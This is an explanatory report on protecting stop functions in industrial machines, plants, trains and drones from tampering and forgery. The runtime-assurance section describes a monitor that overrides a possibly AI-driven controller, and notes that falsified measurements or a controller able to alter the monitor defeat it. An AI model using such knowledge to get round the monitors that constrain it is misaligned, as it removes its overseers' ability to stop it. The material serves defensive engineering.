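A warehouse robot can usually just stop, but a chemical plant is harder to stop. Ahmed and Zhou note that shutting down a plant is far more complicated than restarting a server, and start-up and shutdown have their own hazards. Even so, operators who suspect that a plant's safety controller has been tampered with should assume that none of its stop functions work, including those that looked unchanged in the comparison.

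Keeping the plant running is defensible only if protections the attacker cannot reach, such as a relief valve suited to the upset in question, still cover every severe hazard. Meanwhile, staff can lower the pressure and the amount of material in the vessel, and watch gauges that do not depend on the controller. If no such protection exists, they should bring the process to its safe state by hand, in the normal order. Cutting the power could be dangerous where cooling or stirring has to continue.

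Operators need to shut the intruder out before restoring anything. At the Polish heating plant, the attackers were active from about 5:30 until 10:10 in the morning, and the operators began recovery at about 7:30. CERT Polska points out that the attackers were therefore in the network for more than two and a half hours of the repair and could have undone it.

Restoring controllers quickly can also destroy evidence. The operators' factory resets erased logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them. A plant can avoid much of this problem by sending copies of its logs to a separate server as events happen. Without such copies, it should save what it can from one controller before resetting it, if the process allows the delay.

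### Backups that contain the attack

An intruder may have been present for months, so even a recent backup can include the tampering. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies tell owners to test backups in advance, keep them offline in locked storage, and verify that a backup contains no malicious logic before loading it. This check takes minutes if the plant recorded the fingerprint of each approved program. Otherwise, an engineer has to compare the backup with the design documents line by line.

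Restoring an older backup has a different risk. A backup from before the intrusion may also predate the foaming product. Using it would then bring back the 90 per cent limit and leave the reactor unsafe, even though the file contains no tampering. Staff have to reapply every approved change made since the backup.

The controller is seldom the only device affected. The agencies advise checking the modems, operator displays and workstations too, and reinstalling the software on any the attackers reached. An infected workstation could reload the malicious logic during the repair. Some devices may be beyond repair, such as the controller the attackers entered through in the heating plant, which would not start even after a factory reset. Plants that depend on such devices need spares and a way to run without them.

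### Testing before restart

A matching program shows that the logic is right, but not that the feed valve closes. Before restart, staff should therefore test each stop function from the sensor to the valve, and check more than whether the valve moves.

For the reactor, a technician would slowly raise the level signal and note the value at which the valve starts to close. Nothing should happen at 84 per cent, and the valve should close at 85. The technician would also time the closure and check that the alarm appears on the operator display. If the ordinary control system could also close the valve, the technician would have to confirm that the safety controller closed it.

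After the test, staff make a new trusted copy, set the switch to "run" and lock away the key. They should treat the first days after restart as higher risk, because whoever made the change knows the plant and may try again.

### Is patching safety equipment worth the cost?

Engineers often object that security advice ignores how safety equipment works. Unlike an office computer, which can install an update overnight, a safety controller may have to wait for the next planned shutdown, and the plant then has to check that the update has not altered any stop function. Ahmed and Zhou say that devices in such systems typically work for 15 to 20 years and are difficult to upgrade because they must keep running. Caution is reasonable, since a faulty update could itself disable a stop function.

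The FBI, CISA and other US agencies advise installing patches during planned maintenance, but say that flaws attackers are known to exploit may have to take priority. They also recommend a risk assessment before taking any defensive measure. The NSA and its partners want owners to try updates on a test system first.

The objection is strong against frequent patching but weak against most of the other measures here. Taking a controller off the internet, changing a default password, locking away a key and comparing a program with its trusted copy do not change the certified software. The attackers in the 2026 campaign in the United States did not need a new flaw in the controllers, so a fully patched controller with an open internet connection could still have lost its shutdown logic.

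Some weaknesses need a patch, including the firmware flaw that TRITON exploited and the one that made Hitachi's signature check unreliable. If attackers can reach the controller from another network, waiting two years for the next shutdown is hard to justify. Waiting is safer if the controller is on a separate network with its key switch set to RUN, but the controller is still exposed each time an engineer turns the key to load a change. The plant should install the patch at the first shutdown that allows a full test, and until then check the workstation and the approved file before anyone turns the key.

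## Which stops can no software cancel?

Signatures, mode switches and program comparisons protect the software that carries out a stop. Engineers can also build stops that work whatever the software does. The classic example for machines is an emergency-stop circuit made only of switches, wires and relays.

### Two relays in series

Suppose a motor gets its power through two relays in series, K1 and K2. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed and a spring opens. In a dual-channel circuit, an emergency stop works like this:

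1. A person presses the button, which opens two separate contacts, one for each relay.
2. Both electromagnets lose their current.
3. The springs open the power contacts of K1 and K2.
4. The motor loses its power. Either relay alone would have been enough.

No program controls the electromagnets, so a remote intruder cannot keep the relays closed once someone has pressed the button.

A spark between opening contacts can weld them together. If K1 welds, K2 still stops the motor, but the machine then depends on a single relay. *What is a force-guided relay?*, from the relay manufacturer IDEC, describes a mechanical link inside each relay that lets a monitoring contact close only when the power contacts are open. If the power contacts weld, the monitoring contact stays open. The start circuit runs through the monitoring contacts of both relays, so the start button does nothing until someone replaces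 K1.

The check reveals a weld only when the relay is supposed to open. A machine that runs for months without stopping could end up with welds in both relays, so it needs regular test stops.

### Safe torque off

Many newer machines stop the motor with *safe torque off* (STO), a function of the drive (the electronic unit that powers the motor). STO leaves the drive connected to the mains but prevents it from turning the motor.

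*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains how safe torque off (STO) works. The drive converts mains power to direct current, which six electronic switches then chop to create a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. The switches have to open and close in a complex pattern. The drive's processor generates this pattern and sends it to them through optocouplers, which transmit signals as light. STO cuts power to the optocouplers, so the pattern can't reach the switches even if the processor keeps generating it.

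STO therefore protects against tampering as well as faults, because it also blocks the switching pattern from malicious software in the processor. Two simultaneous faults in the switches could still jerk the motor by up to half a turn, but could not keep it turning.

STO normally has two channels. In Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019), each channel cuts a different power supply that the switches' control chips need. The chips reported the loss of power after 2.8 milliseconds on one channel and 7.6 on the other. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about a centimetre in 7.6 milliseconds. The motor then coasts, so a robot that has to stop quickly also needs brakes.

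The self-tests depend on software. In the Texas Instruments design, a microcontroller checks the channels with short test pulses, and an intruder who controlled it could hide a failed channel. The stop would still work as long as the other channel did.

Unlike STO, a drive's ordinary "enable" input sends its signal through the processor, though the two are easy to confuse because both stop the motor. An emergency-stop button wired only to the enable input would depend on the software it is supposed to override. Werner and colleagues rate a stop that relies on this input alone no higher than performance level b, the second-lowest of five grades.

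### How software gets back into the path

The trade publication Motion Control Tips writes that STO overrides all software functions, but this is true only once something has removed the signal from the STO input.

In the simplest arrangement in SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept*, the emergency-stop button acts on a safety relay, which switches off the drive's STO input. SEW-EURODRIVE also offers a safety card that replaces the relay. Eaton sells a configurable safety relay that implements the emergency stop with ready-made software blocks, and Schneider Electric's *STO* describes a drive that receives the stop request from safety logic. On many machines, the request also travels over a network. These designs save wiring and let one button stop several machines in a set order. But an intruder who changes the safety program can prevent the request from reaching the drive, even though the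 drive's STO hardware still works.

Werner and colleagues point out that almost every safety function beyond STO, including limits on speed and position, needs microprocessors. A stored position limit can replace the physical switch at the end of a machine's travel. The stored limit is easier to adjust than the switch, but an attacker can also change it without touching the machine.

Category 1 stops have a similar weakness if they rely on a timer alone. If the timer is set to one second and an intruder controls the drive, a robot can travel another 1.5 metres at full speed. Werner and colleagues consider monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose if the drive accelerated it. The monitoring detects such acceleration quickly, but it also runs on processors.

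Designers can combine both approaches by wiring the button's own contacts in series with the safety controller's output. Either can then remove the STO signal, and the controller cannot restore it while the button is down.

### Springs, bolts and steel blocks

Some limits need no electricity. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening until the pressure is high enough to lift the disc. The pressure-vessel calculation showed how much such a valve contributes when an intruder has defeated both digital layers.

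An *overspeed trip* stops a steam turbine before it spins fast enough to break apart. In the mechanical version, a spring holds an off-centre bolt inside the shaft. The outward force on the bolt rises with the square of the speed, and at the speed limit it overcomes the spring. The bolt then strikes a lever, which releases a spring-loaded valve that shuts off the steam. An *end stop* is a steel block that a crane or robot joint cannot pass.

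Someone who wants to change a mechanical limit, such as a relief valve's pressure setting, has to go to the machine with tools. But legitimate changes take just as much work, and a relief valve can corrode without triggering a warning. Other equipment can also cancel the protection. If there is a motorised shut-off valve between the vessel and its relief valve, an intruder can close the shut-off valve from the control system and keep the pressure from reaching the relief valve.

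In US energy policy, the principle behind these devices is called *cyber-informed engineering*. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes it as using design decisions and engineering controls to remove routes for an attack or reduce its consequences, preferably from the earliest design stages. The US Department of Energy's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (2023) sets out 12 principles for the engineers who design physical equipment, not security specialists. Consequence-driven methods identify the worst events, and cyber-informed engineering applies the same thinking across the whole design.

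According to Waterfall Security's summary, the department's strategy includes "unhackable safeties". "Unhackable" describes a spring more accurately than a whole installation, as the motorised shut-off valve shows. The laboratory itself calls the method "emerging", so the case for it still rests mainly on engineering arguments.

### The heartbeat and the distance it costs

A supervisor's remote stop has no wire to the robot, so the robot relies on a heartbeat, a signal the remote sends repeatedly. Each heartbeat restarts a countdown in the robot's receiver, and the robot keeps moving while the countdown runs. If it reaches zero, the receiver removes the STO signal and the brakes engage.

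Take a robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, has a timeout of 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, contact fails just after a heartbeat has arrived:

distance during the timeout = 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m

braking distance = 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 m

total = 0.86 m

The few milliseconds that the drive takes to respond add about a centimetre. A longer timeout tolerates more gaps in the radio signal but lets the robot travel further:

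| Timeout | Travel before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.30 m | 0.86 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 1.31 m |
| 1 s | 1.50 m | 2.06 m |

Slowing down helps more than shortening the timeout. At half the speed, with the original timeout, the robot stops within 0.29 metres.

Many computers contain a similar device, a *watchdog timer*, which restarts them if their software stops sending a regular signal. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) warns that the watchdog itself can fail. A more important weakness during an attack is that the signal doesn't show which software is sending it, so malicious software that has taken over a computer can keep sending it and prevent a restart indefinitely.

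### A watchdog that needs a signature

An *authenticated watchdog* removes this weakness by requiring a signature that the device's own software cannot produce. Xu, Huber and colleagues built one as part of CIDER, a recovery system described in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (2019).

When the device starts, trusted code sets the watchdog's countdown and gives it the public key of the owner's server. Nothing can undo either setting until the next reset. To keep running, the device's software has to fetch a fresh random number from the watchdog and send it to the server, together with evidence of which software the device started with. If the server accepts the evidence, it signs a ticket that contains the random number and the extra seconds allowed. The watchdog checks the ticket and extends the countdown.

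The watchdog resets the device through a separate wire when its countdown runs out, and only a valid ticket from the server can postpone the reset. Malware cannot forge a ticket, and it cannot reuse an old one because the random number would be wrong. Once the server stops issuing tickets, the countdown runs out and the device resets. Trusted code then runs before anything else and can install clean software.

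Xu and colleagues tested the system on three small computers. The table gives the extra start-up time, and how much the system slowed other programs when the device fetched a new ticket every minute.

| Computer | Extra start-up time, valid start-up ticket stored | Extra start-up time, no ticket | Extra start-up time, software update | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge, about $240 | 0.27 s | 5.44 s | 14.6 s | 0.28% |
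| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, about $35 | 0.48 s | 7.35 s | 19.5 s | 0.32% |
| Nucleo-L476RG, about $15 | 4.34 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s | 0.64% |

On the first two computers, the slowdown was smaller than the variation between test programs. The watchdog's processor cost less than $3, and standard software ran normally for 24 hours with a new ticket every four hours. These are good results, but the evaluation covered only compatibility and performance, so the case for the watchdog's resistance to attackers rests on the design argument.

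The watchdog also doesn't detect an intrusion by itself. The evidence shows which software the device loaded at start-up, so a device infected with malware that alters only the working memory, as TRITON did, could keep receiving tickets. Someone has to notice the attack and tell the server to stop issuing them.

Timing is a larger problem for the warehouse robot, which could travel 90 metres on a one-minute ticket before the watchdog acted. Fetching a ticket from the cloud server took 0.64 seconds on average, more than three times the robot's 0.2-second timeout. The authenticated watchdog limits how long an intruder keeps control, but the robot still needs its emergency stop.

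Resetting the computer does not necessarily stop the machine either, because the wiring determines what the motors do during the restart. To make the expired countdown halt the machine, a designer should connect it to the STO input as well as the reset pin. Some machines should keep working instead. Xu and colleagues suggest that a lift could start a protected "safe mode" program that runs it without a network connection.

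### Successors to CIDER

The separate chip was a drawback for the cheapest devices, so later designs tried to do without it. In *The Lazarus Effect*, Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) moved the watchdog into a protected area of the main processor. Their system, Lazarus, also prevents malware from putting the device into a sleep mode that stops the timer, or from wearing out the device's memory. They report a negligible effect on speed. However, the watchdog is software again, and depends on the processor's separation between protected and ordinary programs.

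*GAROTA* (2021) targets even simpler processors and lets events other than a timer start the trusted code. An incoming message can trigger a reset immediately, which would suit a stop command better than waiting for a countdown.

*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) disputes the claim that the two systems can always recover a device. It finds that attackers can make a device unavailable by manipulating its tickets and, more seriously, can prevent recovery altogether by exploiting a weakness in the trusted code. Its proposed redesign raised availability during a network attack from 1.66 to 99.95 per cent. The higher figure counts time in a minimal mode as uptime, so the device may not have done its normal job throughout. A minimal mode might keep a cooling pump turning but leave a warehouse robot standing still.

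### A simple controller that can take over

A stop that removes power can respond in only one way, but *runtime assurance* allows a gentler response. A complex controller, which may be a trained AI model, runs the machine while a small monitor checks each command. If a command could lead to a state from which the machine can no longer stay within its limits, the monitor hands control to a simple safe controller. Engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the safe controller are correct, but not the complex controller. One well-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Bulusu lists among the standard defences for such machines.

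Suppose the warehouse robot must not drive off the edge of a loading dock. Its top speed is 1.5 metres per second, and the monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds. The robot could travel 0.15 metres between checks and would then need 0.56 metres to brake. If the edge is less than 0.71 metres away, the safe controller takes over and brakes. The complex controller may plan any route, because the monitor uses only the distance to the edge and one short equation.

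The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **True measurements.** If an attacker makes the robot appear a metre further from the edge than it is, the monitor acts too late. A separate sensor that looks down at the floor would be harder to deceive than a position on a map.
- **A correct model of the machine.** On a wet floor where the robot brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, it would go 0.56 metres over the edge.
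- **A safe controller that works from every state in which it might take over.** Braking is enough for the robot, but a drone in flight needs a controller that can land it.
- **A protected switch.** The complex controller's commands must have no other route to the motors, and its software must not be able to change the monitor or delay its checks.

The last condition is difficult to meet if everything runs on one computer. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) offers a partial solution, an isolated timer that forces the computer to restart. After each restart, the timer lets the processor set the time of the next one only once, so an intruder who takes over later cannot postpone it. A monitor on a separate processor would give continuous protection but would require more hardware.

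Runtime assurance would also help when a manipulated image makes an AI-controlled robot unresponsive to instructions. The monitor can apply the brakes whatever the model outputs, provided the same attacker has not falsified the monitor's measurements.

### Ending a drone's flight

An *independent flight termination system* is a last resort for a drone that no longer responds to its operator or its autopilot. It has its own radio receiver and battery, a switch that cuts the motors, and often a parachute. Because it shares no software with the autopilot, malware in the autopilot can't block it.

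A drone keeps moving forward as it falls after its motors are cut. If it is flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 120 metres, it falls for about five seconds and lands up to 75 metres further on, ignoring air resistance and wind. The operator therefore has to terminate the flight at least that far before any area the drone must not reach, and there must be no people on the ground below that last stretch.

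A parachute softens a drone's impact but makes its landing point less certain. A descent from 120 metres at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds, and in that time a wind of 8 metres per second can carry the drone about 190 metres.

The system also needs an independent way to detect that the drone has strayed. A second satellite receiver on board would pick up the same false signals as the autopilot's, so both would report that the drone was still inside its permitted area. Ground radar, or an operator who can see the drone, would provide a separate check. Loss of radio contact alone should not end the flight, since a jammer can cause it.

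### People, tools and falling loads

The limits in these examples are all simple quantities, such as pressure, speed or distance to an edge. A rule like "do not hit a person" is different because the machine must first recognise a person. No spring or relay can do that, and a monitor that relies on a vision model inherits the model's mistakes.

Engineers usually replace the rule with a cruder one that a machine can enforce. The robot's protective field stops it for anything within two metres, including cardboard boxes. Engineers can also make a collision less harmful. Werner and colleagues note that limiting a motor's torque does this, but that no single speed is safe for every machine. At 0.3 metres per second, the warehouse robot would have one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at full speed and would stop within about 8 centimetres of the last heartbeat. Its deliveries would take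 five times as long, so this limit makes most sense in aisles where people work.

Someone with physical access can still disable these devices. They can use a cabinet key to get in and run a wire past both relays, clamp a relief valve shut with a spanner, or open a CIDER device and unplug the watchdog's reset wire. Xu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their claims, as do Huber and colleagues. The devices are still worth having because an attacker must visit each machine to tamper with it, whereas one stolen password may give access to a whole fleet. Locks, seals and regular inspections make tampering harder to do and easier to notice. These measures do less against staff who bypass a stop because it slows them down.

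A stop that no software can cancel will also act when stopping is wrong. Werner and colleagues warn that cutting the torque lets a suspended load fall unless a mechanical brake holds it. The usual solution is a spring-applied brake that electricity holds open, so that it grips when the power fails. The warehouse robot's brakes have to hold the full load if it stops on a ramp, and someone has to be able to release them by hand and push the robot out of the way if it stops in front of a fire exit.

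## Can a stop command be protected from forgery and still always work?

Safety engineers want anyone who sees a person in danger to be able to press an emergency-stop button, even a visitor who has never seen the machine before, so the button has no password. Security engineers want a machine to accept commands only from authorised people. These aims rarely conflict with a wired button, because a saboteur has to walk up to the machine to press it. With a radio link, someone in the car park can halt a robot that accepts any stop message. The robot can check who sent the message before halting, but then a lost cryptographic key can leave a genuine stop command unanswered.

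### False alarms on Polish railways

Polish trains carry an analogue radio system called Radio-stop, which halts them when someone transmits an alarm signal. The system does not check who sent the signal. Over one weekend in late August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that more than 20 connections ran late in the West Pomeranian province. The men arrested included a police officer.

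Each stop did little harm by itself. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that 25 trains stopped on one day of the series, with an average delay of 7 minutes, or about three hours in total. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, the president of PKP PLK, which manages Poland's railway lines, defended the open system. He said that false signals were fairly common but never affected safety, and that Radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events. If he is right, the design is reasonable, because preventing one collision matters more than avoiding many short delays.

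Poland's internal security agency, ABW, gives a more serious account. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes "dangerous situations" on lines in Lower Silesia from March 2024 until officers caught a man trying to halt another train. Both organisations have a stake in their version, since PKP PLK was defending its own system and ABW was announcing an arrest it had made. The claim "never affected safety" is too strong, because a stop that protects a train from collision can still throw a standing passenger to the floor.

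The remedy has been slow. In 2023, PKP PLK's president promised to speed up the replacement of analogue radios, which would cost about 200 million złoty in total, with train operators paying most of it. At one point the operators still had 42 per cent of their devices to replace, according to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that PKP PLK would begin studying an alarm signal that year that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025)). The company was also replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle such a signal. The train operators would have to accept the change too, because the new signal must work on every train.

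The lasting solution is a digital railway radio network called GSM-R, whose emergency calls will replace Radio-stop. The ministry could not give a completion date because PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule. By February 2026, the network was going live on about 1,500 kilometres of line, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), while the current project is meant to cover about 13,800. PKP PLK says the new network greatly reduces the risk of false alarms, but gives no figures from the lines that already use it.

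### The brakes at the end of American trains

Long American freight trains have a radio device on the last wagon. It reports the wagon's status to the locomotive and, as SecurityWeek explains, can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025, the US agency CISA warned that the link between this device and the one in the locomotive has weak authentication. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) explains that the messages rely on a checksum. It detects interference but, like the one on the Universal Robots arms, does not show who calculated it. Someone within radio range could therefore send brake commands that the device accepts.

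CISA names two possible results, a sudden stop and an induced brake failure, so the same weakness could cause a false stop or disable a real one. The advisory's only explanation of the brake failure is that forged commands might overwhelm the brake systems. CISA knows of no public case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

Much of CISA's interim advice is its standard advice for industrial equipment, such as keeping devices off the internet and behind firewalls, which does little against a transmitter beside the track. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, plans no software fix because the weakness is in a protocol that several manufacturers share. If one railway secured only its locomotives, they could no longer command the old devices at the rear of their trains, so the industry has to replace both ends. OODA Loop's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* says this means replacing roughly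 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 rear devices, starting in 2026, and that researchers first reported the flaw more than a decade earlier.

### Emergencies that never happened

Instead of forging the stop command, an attacker can also imitate the sensor that triggers it. In the Princeton thesis *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, Mosenia (2017) calls this class of attack DISASTER, short for "dedicated intelligent security attacks against sensor-triggered emergency responses". The attacker exploits weaknesses in a safety mechanism to set off its emergency response when there is no emergency. Mosenia demonstrated such attacks on home and industrial automation systems, including wireless sensors that measure the level in a tank.

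The thesis lists life-threatening conditions, economic damage and overridden access controls among the consequences. A building that unlocks its doors during a fire alarm will also unlock them for a burglar who can imitate a smoke detector. This attacker wants the side effect of the safety response and may not care about the interruption. Protecting only the stop command would not prevent the attack, because the controller issues a genuine command in response to a false reading. Messages from wireless sensors therefore need the same protection as commands from people.

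### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Designers can ease the conflict by requiring less proof of authority for a stop than for anything that removes protection. If an unauthorized person stops the warehouse robot, the site loses a few minutes, but an unauthorized restart may send the robot into someone kneeling in front of it to free a jammed pallet.

The button on the robot's body can work for anybody without further proof, because they must be standing next to the robot to press it. A radio stop command should come from a handset that the site has registered. To restart the robot, someone should have to go to it, check the area around it and reset it by hand. Raising its speed limit or switching off its scanner should also require a second person's approval, and the robot should restore the limit automatically after a set time.

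This *asymmetric authority* only works if each command has its own secret key. Many people need a handset, so one will eventually be lost or stolen. If its key can only stop robots, whoever has it can cause false stops until the site blocks the handset. If the same key also authorises restarts, that person can start a robot that a worker has just stopped.

On Polish railways, anyone with a suitable radio can stop a train, but the driver and the dispatcher check with each other whether the alarm was genuine before the train moves again. PKP PLK's president said that this takes a few minutes. The check keeps false stops short, but a hurried dispatcher could dismiss a real alarm.

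A command that is easy to send has to lead to a safe state. For a drone, "land now" can be easy to send, but "cut the motors" should require strong proof that the command is genuine. A chemical plant should not let just any handset stop a cooling pump. In such systems a false stop can be as harmful as a missing one, so making stop commands easier to send than other commands helps little, and the designer has to make the communication link more reliable.

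### How a machine recognises a genuine command

In *message authentication*, the handset and the robot share a secret key. The handset uses the key to calculate a short code, or tag, from the message and sends the tag with the message. The robot repeats the calculation and compares the tags. An attacker who can read the message and knows the formula still cannot produce the right tag without the key.

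Short tags are quick to send but easier to guess. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible tags, and an attacker who tries them at random needs that many attempts on average. At 100 attempts a second, the time depends heavily on the length:

average time to a correct guess = 2ⁿ ÷ 100 seconds

A 16-bit tag would withstand guessing for about 11 minutes and a 32-bit tag for about 500 days. A receiver can slow the guessing by refusing all messages for a while after several wrong tags. This rule is sound for restart commands but dangerous for stops, because an attacker could send a few messages with wrong tags to make the robot ignore the supervisor's genuine stop.

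A tag does not prevent *replay*, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The usual defence is a counter, which gives each message a higher number than the one before. The robot rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. If it last accepted message 4,120, it rejects a recording of message 4,118.

A counter alone doesn't stop an attacker from delaying a message. Suppose a site allows restarts by radio and a supervisor sends message 4,121, "restart". The attacker jams the robot's receiver and records the message. The robot doesn't restart, so a worker walks over to look at it. The attacker then sends the recording, and the robot accepts it because it has never seen number 4,121. To prevent this, the robot can require the reply to include a fresh random number it has just sent, as the authenticated watchdog does, and set a time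 limit of, say, one second. This requires a two-way link, which adds another possible point of failure.

All of these checks can also reject a genuine command, for example after a technician replaces a handset's battery and resets its counter to zero, or installs a new key in the handset but not in the robot. If such problems block one genuine stop in 1,000, they add 0.001 to the probability of failure on demand. The remote stop then cannot reach SIL 3, however reliable its other parts are.

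A designer can reduce this problem by having the robot slow to 0.3 metres per second and alert the supervisor when a stop message fails the check, then halt completely only if a valid stop arrives. A forger could still make the robot slow, but a supervisor with a faulty handset would get most of the protection. The wired button on the robot should skip the check.

Keys are harder to manage on a railway than in a warehouse. A driver who sees a blocked track has to warn trains that belong to other companies, so their radios must be able to verify the warning. If every radio in the country shared one secret key, it would leak sooner or later, because a thief could extract it from a single stolen radio. Giving each radio its own key avoids this, but then every train needs up-to-date information about which radios are still valid, even where reception is poor.

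### When the link goes silent

The designer also has to decide what the machine does when it receives no signal. A machine that stops on silence needs a continuous heartbeat signal to keep running. One that continues on silence runs until it receives a stop command, as Polish trains do with Radio-stop. In the table, forgery means the attacker can imitate valid messages, either because the link has no authentication or because the key was stolen. A lost key means the operator no longer has a working key.

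| Problem | Stop on silence | Continue on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | False stop | Remote stop does not work |
| Forgery | Forged heartbeats keep the machine running after the operator has stopped sending | False stop |
| Lost key | False stop, and no restart until the site installs a new key | Remote stop does not work, perhaps without anyone noticing |

Authentication prevents forgery as long as the key stays secret, but it doesn't prevent jamming. If a machine stops when it loses the signal, a jammer can always cause a false stop, though authentication still keeps an attacker from using forged signals to hold the machine in motion. If the machine continues when it loses the signal, authentication prevents forged stops, but the operator can't rely on the remote stop while someone is jamming the link.

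The warehouse robot should stop when the signal is lost, because standing still is usually safe and everyone can tell from the gap that something is wrong. A drone should fly to a landing place stored in advance and land there. If it needs satellite navigation to get there, a jammer that blocks satellite navigation as well may defeat this plan, so the drone also needs a way to land where it is.

When trains must stop if the radio goes silent, a radio fault can halt a whole network. Shortly after 11 p.m. on 23 June 2026, a fault in GSM-R, the same kind of radio system that Poland is installing, forced the railway company Deutsche Bahn to halt traffic across Germany, according to XYZ's *Nocny paraliż kolei w Niemczech. Duże opóźnienia i odwołane pociągi* (2026). The radio worked again after about an hour. Wirtualna Polska's *Kolejowy paraliż w Niemczech. Przewoźnicy ostro żądają śledztwa* (2026)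 reports that traffic was interrupted for about two hours. The cause was unknown at the time, and the reports describe a fault, not an attack.

The halt was orderly, with all trains held at stations, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). Passengers could at least get off. But one fault in a shared digital network stopped trains across Germany, whereas the false signals sent over Poland's analogue system in August 2023 stopped only trains near a transmitter. Poland is therefore accepting greater dependence on one network in return for fewer small false stops and a lower risk of forgery. This is probably worthwhile, provided the operators keep a second way to warn drivers.

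### From false stops to disabled ones

False stops wear down the people who deal with them. Suppose a robot's scanner halts it once every working day for no visible reason, and once a year because someone has stepped in front of it. In a year of about 250 working days, that makes about 250 false stops and one real one. A worker who assumes that every stop is false will be right more than 99% of the time.

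At first, someone would probably still check the floor before each restart. After a few weeks, people would press reset as they walked past. Then a supervisor who was behind on deliveries would ask a technician to do something about the stops, and the technician would bridge the scanner. Anyone who meant to disable the scanner would have got the staff to do it, without touching the robot. Mosenia's list of consequences includes "unintended ignorance", which fits the earlier stage, when people stop taking alarms seriously.

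This gives a site more reason to worry about an attacker who can only cause false stops. A jammer in the car park cannot itself keep the warehouse robot moving towards a person, but after a month of false stops the staff may disable the stop function, and then the robot could keep moving. Earlier evidence that users change protective settings they find too restrictive makes this plausible, though none of the documented attacks on stop functions has clearly worked this way.

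Sites can prevent it by treating an unexplained stop as a fault to investigate. The robot should record which input caused each stop, so that staff can tell a dirty scanner from a missing heartbeat. If several robots lose their heartbeat in the same corner of the building, that would suggest interference, and a technician can look for the source. If the robots have to keep working in the meantime, lowering their speed limit is better than bridging a scanner. Fast restarts also help, as long as someone still checks the area, because a one-minute stop creates less pressure than a twenty-minute one.

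### A safety check that let an intruder in

False stops cause harm through people's reactions, and even a correct reaction can give an attacker an opening. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when operators respond to a fault exactly as their procedures require. The method combines three kinds of diagram that different teams normally keep separate. An attack graph shows the steps an intruder could take through a network, a fault tree shows how small failures grow into large ones, and an event tree lists the safety responses that follow a fault. Software then searches the combined model for sequences that lead from an intruder in the office network to a disaster.

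The Colorado State University researchers tried this on a simulated version of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a chemical process widely used as a benchmark. The test bench ran on virtual machines and included an operator display, a PLC, an engineering workstation and a firewall between the office and plant networks. The model contained 32 faults, each with five or six safety responses. The disaster was a ruptured reactor.

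When the model included only the attacks and the faults, the software found a way for the intruder to disturb the reactor's pressure but no way to rupture the reactor. It found a way to rupture the reactor once the researchers added the safety responses. The disturbance looks like a failed pressure sensor, and the procedure tells operators to inspect the PLC's program from the engineering workstation, which until then has been off the network. Once they connect the workstation, the intruder can reach it and use it to load false pressure settings. The operators may still think the procedure ended in a normal recovery.

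The inspection is worth keeping because comparing the program with a trusted copy is the best way to find a change to shutdown logic, although skipping it did remove this attack path in the model. Podder and colleagues recommend isolating the workstation during the inspection or adding other network controls. When they made the workstation unreachable in the model, the attack sequence failed. A plant could get the same result by using a workstation that connects only to the controller. It could also keep the mode switch in run throughout the inspection so that nobody can load anything.

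The study is good evidence that this kind of path can exist, but weak evidence about how often it does. The researchers replayed the sequence on the test bench, but the plant was simulated and the PLC was software on a virtual machine, with no physical key to block the false settings. They also assumed that the intruder was already in the office network and could get past the firewall. The model has no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the path is likely. It also doesn't show that a real reactor would burst, because the last steps assume that the pressure relief and other technical protection fail too. A spring-loaded relief valve of the right size could stop the sequence at that point.

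The intruder in the example can also send commands to the PLC before the workstation comes online. The attackers in the 2026 campaign against US controllers did not need anyone at the plant to connect a workstation. The hidden path matters most at sites that have already closed such direct routes.

The search took only 0.8 seconds for the model of the plant, although experts first had to check that all three diagrams used the same terms for the same things. Site engineers can do the central check without any software by asking what each emergency procedure connects, unlocks or switches to manual, and who could use that while it lasts. The procedure for a suspected false stop deserves the same scrutiny, because it often ends with someone opening a remote session to find out what went wrong.

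### One robot, one aisle or the whole fleet

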